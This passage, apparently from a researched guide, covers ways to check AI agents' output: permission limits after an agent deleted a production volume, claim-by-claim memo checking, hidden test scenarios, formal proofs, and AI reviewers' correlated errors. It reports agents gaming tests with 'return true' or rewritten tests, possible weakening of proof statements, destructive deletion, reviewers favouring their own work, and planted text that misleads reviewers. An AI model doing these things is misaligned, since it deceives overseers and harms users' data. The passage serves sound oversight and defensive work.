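Crane and Railway disagree about one of the missing limits. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the option wasn't obvious when creating a token. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict a program to one workspace, project or environment. They limit where it can act more than what it can do there, so a token for managing production domains might still have let a program delete production data.

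Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion by direct command, which the agent used, took effect immediately. This gap was dangerous for people as well as agents. Eleven days before the agent's deletion, a customer trying to fix a fault had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command, according to a support request titled *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026). In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee confirmed that the 48-hour window didn't apply.

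A token without permission to delete would have stopped the agent. A confirmation prompt might have stopped it, if the person shown the prompt had read it. The 48-hour delay would have let the deletion through but made it easy to reverse, even if nobody had noticed the danger at the time. Railway now applies that delay to direct commands as well.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, but the rental firms were PocketOS's customers and turned to it for help. IMDA likewise holds the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for its actions, and recommends that contracts with suppliers settle each side's obligations in advance.

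### Errors that break no limit

The hypothetical organisation whose agents write 100,000 reports a month could adopt many of these measures, such as giving the agents read-only access to customers' files, removing their ability to send email and naming a manager who answers for the reports. The agents then could not easily alter a file or send it to a stranger. But 2,000 of the reports could still be wrong, because an agent that is allowed to write reports can write false statements in them.

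Some limits make errors less likely. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires and found that it sometimes relied on expired documents. The developers organised the source material by version and expiry date so the agent would use only current documents. This removes one cause of wrong answers, but the agent can still misread a current document.

Several of IMDA's case studies rely on human reviewers for accuracy. At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, agents draft memos about the sources of clients' wealth. The agents can't start work on their own or make any decision about a client, and staff must validate what they write. PwC's users must also check each draft. In both cases, confidence in the text depends on people reviewing every item, and reviewers miss some errors.

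Naming a responsible manager has a similar limitation. The manager can correct a report, compensate a customer and change the process, but customers still cannot tell from this whether the report they are reading is right.

Restricting one agent may not cap the damage its errors cause. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which a made-up inventory figure leads later steps to order far too much stock. The agent that produced the figure may have had no power to buy anything. To cap the loss, the company also has to restrict what other agents and employees can do with an unchecked figure, for example by holding any unusually large order until someone has counted the stock.

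## Tests, recalculation and proofs

A program can catch some of the false statements that permissions don't prevent, provided someone has defined the error precisely enough for it to be detected without judgement. The program can then check all 100,000 of the invented organisation's reports, applying the same test to each.

The table lists five such checks, from the weakest guarantee to the strongest. Each needs a *specification*, a written statement of the requirements an output must meet.

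| Check | What goes in | What a pass guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and consistency | An output and a list of rules | The output obeys the rules | Whether the content is true |
| Comparison with a source | A claim and the source it cites | The source agrees with the claim | Whether the source is right |
| Recalculation | The input figures and a formula | The arithmetic is right | Whether these were the right figures and formula |
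| Software tests | A program and some cases with expected results | The program gives those results in those cases | Every other case |
| Formal proof | A precise statement and a proof of it | The statement holds in every case it covers | Whether it is the statement people wanted |

### Rules and references

Format and consistency checks take little effort. A program can reject a report that has an empty field, a payment dated before the customer opened an account, or a table whose rows don't add up to the total. But a report that gives a payment date as 3 May throughout will pass these checks even if the date in the customer's file is 3 June.

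To catch that error, the program has to compare the report with the file. Language models sometimes invent references, so when a document cites outside sources, the first step is to check that they exist. A program can look each one up in a library catalogue or a database of publications.

A real source may not support the sentence that cites it. For example, a report might claim that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cite a trial that measured only blood pressure. The reference would pass a check that it exists, even though the trial would not support the claim.

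### Checking a document claim by claim

A program has to split a document into claims before it can find the unsupported ones. The sentence "Revenue rose 8% to $5.4 billion because of higher prices" contains three. The program can look up the $5.4 billion in the company's accounts and recalculate the 8% from the previous year's $5 billion. For the third claim, it needs a passage in which the company gives higher prices as the reason.

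Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, applied this method to 1,440 memos that four AI agents had written about 30 companies over 12 quarters. For each memo, the agent received a bundle of official documents, such as the company's quarterly filing and earnings release. The checker then used the same bundle:

1. It split the memo into claims and recorded the type of each one, such as a current figure, a change since last year or an explanation.
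2. It chose a check to suit the type. It looked up current figures, recalculated changes and searched the text for explanations.
3. It confirmed that the claim and the evidence concerned the same company, period, units and accounting definition. Without this step, a correct quarterly figure could seem to contradict a correct annual one.
4. It gave the claim a label. "Refuted" meant that the evidence directly contradicted the claim, and "unverified" meant that the evidence couldn't settle it.

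The memos contained 77,272 claims, about 54 each. The checker refuted between 1.17% and 1.77% of them, depending on the agent. Yet between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim, because a memo with dozens of claims has dozens of chances to be wrong. If each of *n* claims independently has a probability *p* of being refuted, the probability that a memo contains at least one is

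1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Claude's memos had about 50 claims each, of which the checker refuted 1.28%, so the formula gives a 47% chance that a memo contains at least one refuted claim. The actual share was 41%. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the formula gives about 68%, but the actual share was 37% because its errors clustered. Codex memos with any refuted claims had three on average, about twice as many as the other agents' memos. An organisation that quotes an error rate therefore has to say whether it is counting claims or documents.

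People reviewed 200 of the claims the checker had refuted and agreed with it on 188, or 94%. This is evidence that most of the errors it reported were real, but it doesn't measure how many wrong claims the checker missed. The checker fully verified only 37% to 47% of each agent's claims. The rest were partly verified, unverified or not factual claims. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found statements about events after the reporting period. The checker could easily label these "unverified" rather than refuted, because nothing in the bundle contradicted them. A memo with no refuted claims may therefore still contain many that nobody has confirmed.

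Even a verified claim is only as good as the source. If a company misstates its revenue, a memo that repeats the figure passes.

### Tests that agents pass without doing the work

A software test runs a program on a chosen case and compares the result with the expected one. A test of a tax calculator might enter an income of $50,000 and check that the tax bill comes out as $6,200. Passing shows the calculator is right for that income. Passing a varied set of tests gives some evidence about other incomes too, unless whoever wrote the calculator aimed only to pass the tests.

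Coding agents sometimes pass tests without writing code that works. StrongDM makes software that controls which employees can use which systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's technology chief, reports that its agents began taking shortcuts such as `return true`, which makes part of a program return "yes" whatever the input. If that part decides who may open a file, and the tests try only people who should have access, the code passes every test but lets anyone open the file. An agent that can edit the tests can also cheat by rewriting a test to match its faulty code.

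*Property-based testing* makes the first shortcut harder. The programmer states a general rule, and software checks it against many generated inputs. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers such rules from existing code. The agent found bugs in widely used packages, including NumPy and Pandas, whose developers have already fixed several of them.

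The rule can still be too weak. "Sorting a list doesn't change its length" holds for every correct sorting program, but also for one that returns the list unsorted.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM formed a three-person AI team in July 2025 and barred people from writing or reviewing code. People design specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the results, while agents write and revise the code. After the trouble with `return true`, the team replaced ordinary tests with an arrangement that McCarthy described in February 2026.

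A *scenario* describes a user's task from start to finish, such as joining a company and getting access to its chat system. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, the files the agents work on, so the agents can't rewrite the scenarios or see them and tailor the code to them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to having an outside team test the product. The protection may weaken if agents get repeated feedback on the same scenarios, because they can adjust the code to raise the score.

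The scenarios run against simulated copies of six outside services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta, because thousands of tests an hour would exceed the real services' usage limits and some tests would be dangerous to run on them. Coding agents built the copies from the services' public documentation, aiming for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that programs use to connect to the real services.

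The team measures *satisfaction* instead of requiring every test to pass. Satisfaction is the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model helps judge this, so the measurement isn't purely mechanical.

A high score can hide a serious fault. If software is tested on 200 scenarios, 50 times each, and handles 199 perfectly but always fails to remove a departing employee's access, its satisfaction score is 99.5%. A customer buying security software might still consider that one failure disqualifying.

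Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the builder and the inspector may have the same blind spots. If one agent misreads Slack's documentation while building the copy, and another misreads it the same way while writing the product, the product will work with the copy but fail with the real Slack. Hiding the scenarios doesn't prevent this, because neither agent is cheating. The article adds that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, so a customer who learns the score has little to compare it with.

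Not everything in StrongDM's process comes from the same models, because people choose the scenarios and other companies wrote the connection libraries that the copies must work with. But McCarthy's account explains how the factory works without showing how often its software is wrong. It gives no satisfaction scores, no figure for the share of planted faults that were caught and no count of faults found after release.

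The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

### How a formal proof works

Tests check individual examples, while a *formal proof* covers every case. For example, tests of the claim that two even numbers always add up to an even number could confirm that 2 + 4 = 6 and 10 + 12 = 22, but no set of tests could cover every pair. The proof starts from the fact that an even number is twice a whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is also twice a whole number and therefore even.

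For a computer to check a proof, the author has to write the definitions, the claim and every step in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model or read the proof.

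Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) gives an idea of how much reading a machine-checked proof can save. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof in Lean in 11 days. A mathematician can find out what those lines establish by reading the one-sentence theorem and the definitions it uses.

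Few programs have a specification that short. A payroll system's specification would have to cover tax rules, part-time staff, corrections to earlier payslips and much else. Proofs about software therefore often concern a narrower property that is easier to state.

### The proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes one such project, a collaboration with the company Theorem. It involved 123 open-source libraries, ready-made components that programmers build into other software.

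The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crashes it. A fuzz test can find a crash but can't show that no input causes one. The project turned the tests' expected outcomes into formal statements about the compiled programs, the versions that a processor runs. Claude then proved those statements, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

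EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. For each one, the proofs establish that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, failing one of its own built-in checks or making a memory error, such as writing data outside the space reserved for it.

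The guarantee has several bounds:

- It applies to the chosen entry points, so a fault elsewhere in the same library may remain.
- Each program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and has all its code in one file.
- The programs run on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. A fault in a real chip is outside the model.
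- Claude patched some bugs along the way. Where the proof depended on a patch, it says nothing about the unpatched version that people may still be using.

The proofs also don't show that the libraries produce correct results. A library that opened every photograph upside down could satisfy the no-crash statement.

Even so, the proofs rule out these crashes for every permitted input, which a fuzz test can't do, and the work took only a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. Trying to prove that a program never crashes is a good way to find crashes, because the proof can't succeed while one remains.

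Other projects have since proved different properties. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program compiled for x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V ones. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions.

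In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. At about one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, that is far less to read than the proof itself, though 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully.

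Bugs can also lie just outside what a proof covers. According to kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, ten agents built a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) summarises what happened when Claude helped to attack it. In 105 million runs, the library's own code had no memory errors. But there were two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

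### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks the proof of a statement but can't check that the statement is the one people had in mind. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) takes an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. Its researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false piece of algebra to translate into Lean: if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. Adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, so the right answer is 45.

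The translation added the condition that *x* is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), so the powers of 3 can only be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition can never hold. A proof that the answer is 51 is therefore valid, and so is a proof that it is 45, or a proof that it is 7. None of these proofs applies to the original algebra, where *x* can be a fraction or an irrational number.

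The same thing can happen in an office. A company wants to be sure that its refund program never pays the same claim twice, and the specification says no two refunds may have the same reference number. The program gives every payment a new number, so the proof succeeds, but a customer who submits a claim twice still gets two refunds.

Tolmach and Klaus cite evidence that such mismatches are common. In one study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, and 89.5% of its statements were valid Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI-written models of real software scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the actual code. When asked to model how the Etcd database keeps its copies in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the general method from a published paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Tolmach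 and Klaus work for a firm that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for expertise, but the figures come from other researchers.

Some mismatches may result from how developers train or instruct agents. An agent rewarded for finishing a proof has a reason to weaken the statement until the proof succeeds, much as StrongDM's agents had a reason to write `return true`.

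People can also misread an accurate statement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, checked in Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people who refer to "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without such a force, which the proof doesn't address.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved about it. Keles also wants each announcement to list what the proof assumes. An organisation could apply the same rule to weaker checks by reporting, for example, that "every figure matches the customer's file", which is more informative than "machine-checked".

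Somebody still has to read the specification and compare it with what the organisation wants. They can test it by writing some plainly wrong outputs and checking whether the specification rejects them. A double refund would have exposed the flaw in the rule about reference numbers. This effort is most worthwhile when one specification covers many similar outputs, such as 100,000 reports in the same format. If every code change needs its own specification, reviewers may have almost as much to read as before.

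### What an output leaves out

A check of stated claims can't find an omission, such as a report's failure to mention a letter that would change a customer's case, because there is no claim to check. Suppose 600 of the invented organisation's 2,000 wrong reports are wrong only because of something they omit. Even a flawless claim checker would miss all 600, so it could catch at most 70% of the wrong reports.

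One type of error in the investment memos looks like an exception. Codex wrongly stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure. One memo about the retailer Home Depot described the growth in comparable sales as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. The checker could catch this because the memo made a claim about the figure. If the memo had left out comparable sales, the checker would have had no claim to test.

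An organisation can make some omissions visible by requiring certain content. For example, it could require each report to list every document in the customer's file and mark each one as used or irrelevant. A program could then reject any report that didn't list the letter. If the agent listed the letter but wrongly marked it irrelevant, the report would still pass, because deciding whether a letter matters to a case takes judgement.

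## AI systems that review other AI systems' work

An *AI reviewer* is a model or agent that judges the output of another model or agent. It may be able to make some judgements that a fixed rule can't, such as whether a letter matters to a customer's case. It can read all 100,000 of the invented organisation's reports, which would otherwise take more than a hundred people. But it misses some errors, and a second AI reviewer often misses the same ones.

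### Setting up a reviewer

A reviewer needs instructions, evidence and a format for its verdict. For the invented organisation, the instructions might be to compare every date and amount with the customer's file, look for documents the report omits, and check that the recommendation follows company policy. The evidence would be the report, the whole file and the policy. Without the file, the reviewer could judge only whether the report sounds plausible.

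The instructions given to an AI reviewer can greatly affect how many errors it finds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve reviewer systems on them. When they gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With almost 6,000 words of detailed instructions, it found 61%. With a 471-word version that mostly listed the kinds of error to look for, it found 53%, but 17% of its flags on unaltered papers were false, compared with 4% under the long version.

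Requiring the reviewer to consult the evidence can also help it catch more errors. Claude Code could download the papers that an article cited but never did, and even with the long instructions it caught only 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, a system the researchers built, always retrieves the cited papers and caught 47%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already, this requirement brought no clear gain. A model won't have seen a customer's file in training, so the organisation should probably require its reviewer to open the file every time.

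An AI reviewer can choose the better of two outputs, score a single output, or answer yes or no to each item on a list of criteria (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). The list suits screening best because it shows a person where to look. Each answer can include a reason, the supporting passage and a confidence level.

The organisation also has to decide whether a flagged report goes to a person or back to the agent that wrote it. Sending it back to the agent takes less staff time, but an agent that keeps revising until its report passes review may change the wording without correcting the error.

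### Screening 100,000 reports

Suppose the reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. As before, 2,000 of the 100,000 reports are wrong.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |

The error rate is 0.43% among the reports that pass, compared with 2% among all reports. At ten minutes each, people could read all the flagged reports in about 1,080 hours, which would take seven full-time staff instead of the 111 needed to read every report. About a quarter of the flagged reports are wrong, so reviewers would find errors more often and might stay more alert. They would still miss some of the 1,600 wrong reports that were flagged and release them.

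The reviewer flags 6.5% of the reports, but this is no estimate of the error rate, which is 2%.

The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If it were 40%, 1,200 wrong reports would pass and the error rate among passed reports would be about 1.3%. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on research manuscripts and concludes that current models may be useful for drafting comments under human oversight but aren't suitable as screeners. The study covered a single venue and field, and other tests have found large differences between models. Even so, an organisation shouldn't assume a catch rate of 80% without testing the reviewer on errors planted in its own reports.

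### When two reviewers miss the same errors

Adding a second reviewer, and holding back any report that either one flags, can catch more errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of wrong reports. If their misses are independent, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%, and only 80 of the 2,000 wrong reports will get through.

That is optimistic, because a badly scanned letter or an ambiguous policy can mislead both reviewers. Mistakes that tend to fall on the same items are *correlated errors*. Their correlation is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if two equally accurate reviewers always fail on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of errors that both miss. If the reviewers miss shares *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation is *r*, the share is

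*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *r* × √(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) × *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>))

With both miss rates at 0.2 and a correlation of 0.39, the chance that both reviewers miss an error is 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10.2%. About 205 wrong reports get through, compared with 80 if the misses were independent. The second reviewer still catches 195 of the 400 that the first one missed. But if their false alarms have the same correlation, the second reviewer also holds up about 2,840 more correct reports, or about 15 for each extra error it catches.

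### Nine judges and two effective votes

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

A majority vote can be much more accurate than its members if they err independently. For a panel of *k* judges, a formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes the panel is worth:

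effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean correlation)

The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
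| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel did worse than its best judge on three of the four tasks and about matched it on the fourth. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. A panel may still be safer than picking one judge at random, because an organisation would need reference labels to know which judge was best.

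Agreement among all nine judges was weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it might seem. They agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs in the main set and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

All nine models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models. But more accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

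The correlation varies by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes.

### Pooling flags instead of voting

Several reviewers can be much more useful when they search for errors than when they vote. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

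This is consistent with the result from the nine judges. In a majority vote, a judge who alone notices a problem loses eight to one, but when an organisation pools reviewers' flags, one reviewer is enough to bring the problem to someone's attention. Reviewers can also notice different things in a long paper, whereas the nine judges all answered the same narrow question. Pooling still depends on the reviewers being somewhat independent. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

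False alarms accumulate in the same way, but Litvak didn't measure them. The eleven systems on the leaderboard made 3,641 comments on the ten papers. Many presumably repeat one another, and some may identify real flaws in the original papers, so the number of false ones is unknown. If five reviewers each had an independent false-alarm rate of 5%, and a flag from any one of them delayed a report, they would delay about 22,000 of the invented organisation's 98,000 correct reports.

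The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted from one paper the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Unlike a program that checks only stated claims, an AI reviewer can in principle detect omissions, but these results suggest organisations shouldn't rely on it to do so. A list of required contents would help here too.

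Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, so a harder set replaced it. GPT-5.5's score of 71 therefore doesn't mean that it catches 71% of the errors in ordinary papers. A language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and people checked only a few of its decisions.

### How much reviewers differ

The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues also measured wide differences between systems. The table gives the share of planted errors that each found.

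| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

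Two small models that other researchers had trained to review papers found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

Zubeldia and colleagues, unlike Litvak, also ran the reviewers on unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were false. This differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound work that gets flagged. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 3% were clearly false. Unaltered papers also contain flaws, so a reviewer can flag nearly every paper even when nearly all its flags are correct. An organisation that sent each flagged paper to a person might therefore save no reading.

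Mathematical flags were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Some of the best reviewers found quite different errors. In astrophysics, the correlation between the errors found by Skepthical and those found by Claude Code with detailed instructions was 0.27, and it was close to zero for citations and numerical errors. Using both reviewers would therefore catch more errors than using either alone.

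### Whether models favour their own work

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to judge its own output, or that of closely related models, more favourably than it deserves. If the same model writes and reviews the reports, self-preference could lower the catch rate without anyone noticing.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether AI models favour their own output when judging it against criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas or a piece of code passed a test. When an output failed a criterion, some models were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. GPT-5 showed the most extreme bias when judging code. Its verdicts were right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times more likely to overlook a failure in its own code than in code by unrelated models. A majority vote among models from five developers reduced the bias but did not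 remove it.

Some apparent self-preference may be due to the difficulty of the question, since a model that answers a question wrongly is probably also bad at judging other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) separated the two effects by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours that answer just as often, the cause can't be self-preference. When they applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. Most of the models they tested are now old. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias they found remains after controlling for difficulty, so the question is still open.

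Telling an AI judge that it produced a piece of work can raise the score it gives, even when the claim is false. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ideas that they or other models had selected. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, their preference for their own disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that each gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. Judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt labelled it as their own than when the prompt labelled it as another model's, regardless of who had made it.

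Story ideas have no right answer, which leaves more room for bias. Zubeldia and colleagues found no self-preference in a task with a clear answer key, where models from three developers decided whether a review had found each planted error. Precise criteria and a file to check against may reduce self-preference, although Pombal and colleagues' results show that precise criteria aren't always enough.

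### Reviewing in the same conversation

An AI reviewer may be more lenient if it judges output in the same conversation that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code changes and then rated whether they were correct. In a fresh conversation, they rated a working change higher than a broken one about 99% of the time. When models rated a change in the same response in which they wrote it, the figure fell to 89%. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

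Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews in fresh and shared conversations using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A model that reviewed its work a second time in the same conversation found 23% of the errors, and 21% of its flags matched a planted error. A review in a fresh conversation found 27%, and 32% of its flags matched. But the fresh review wasn't clearly better than a single review in the original conversation, so the strongest evidence is against a second review in the same conversation.

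An AI reviewer probably shouldn't know the track record of the agent whose work it is reviewing. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had models play a survival game in which they could pay to check a partner's work. Four of the six models checked 60–85% less when one partner was always right. That was a sensible way to save money in the game, but an organisation uses a reviewer to catch the rare mistakes of an agent that is usually right.

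Only the author's reasoning, identity and track record are worth withholding from the reviewer. The reviewer still needs the customer's file and the requirements for the report, because without them it can't tell what is missing from the report.

### Text that manipulates a reviewer

Language models can mistake text they are reading for instructions. A customer's letter might contain a sentence addressed to AI systems, or an agent's report might contain a claim that someone has already verified every figure. A reviewer influenced by such text may pass a report it would otherwise flag.

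Khullar and colleagues planted comments in program files to encourage unsafe code, and kept the cases in which a model followed them. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve the resulting unsafe change when the review format presented it as the model's own earlier work. The study measures how lenient a reviewer is after a model has already written unsafe code, and doesn't measure how often planted text can fool a reviewer directly.

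Starting the AI reviewer in a fresh conversation keeps it from seeing the reasoning of the AI that did the work, but it may still read instructions planted in the source file. The organisation can tell the reviewer to treat everything in the file as evidence and never as a command, though a model may fail to follow a rule in its prompt. The organisation can limit the damage by allowing the reviewer only to record a verdict, and by running checks that don't depend on a language model, such as recalculating the figures.

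### Using another developer's model

A model from another developer seems likely to make different mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with the same 150 planted errors, in work that, according to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 errors (43%), while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%).

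However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from Google did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The comparison used one of Claude's better runs with this pairing, and it counted errors as found using an automatic matcher that nobody had checked by hand.

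Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar result with 15 openly available models that judged whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, this share rose slightly.

The formula for shared misses shows how this can happen. Suppose the invented organisation's first reviewer misses 20% of errors. Adding a related model that also misses 20%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.36 with the first reviewer's, would leave about 195 wrong reports. Adding a less similar model that misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.26, would leave about 215. The second model's higher miss rate outweighs its lower correlation, so coming from a different developer is a poor reason to choose a reviewer that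 catches fewer errors.

Another developer's model can also raise false alarms of its own. In Song's experiment, about 9% of the outside models' unmatched flags seemed to come from gaps or biases in those models' knowledge. Most of these were false reports that a feature or tool didn't exist.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Disagreement between reviewers helps to show which reports need a person's attention. For the invented organisation's two reviewers, with a correlation of 0.39 for both misses and false alarms, the reports divide as follows:

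| Verdicts | Reports | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 3,465 | 1,405 | 41% |
| One flags | 6,070 | 390 | 6% |
| Both pass | 90,465 | 205 | 0.2% |

People with little time should start with the reports that both reviewers flag. Reading those that only one reviewer flags would take about 1,000 hours and catch at most 390 more errors. In practice, reviewers can disagree much more often. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the main set, and their majority verdict was right on only 63% of those. If people had checked all 681, they would still have had about two thirds of the work and would have missed the 29 wrong verdicts among the 319 unanimous ones.

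A reviewer's severity ratings help less with sorting its flags. In Song's experiment, the outside models rated 70% of their correct flags major or critical, but also 55% of the flags that matched no planted error.

The organisation can find a few shared errors without reference labels by asking models about a statement and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues showed each model such statements separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But the test misses the shared error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

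Most of the 205 wrong reports that both reviewers pass would probably look like this. Both reviewers also pass the 90,260 correct reports in the group, so people can find the wrong ones only by reading some of the reports that neither reviewer flagged.

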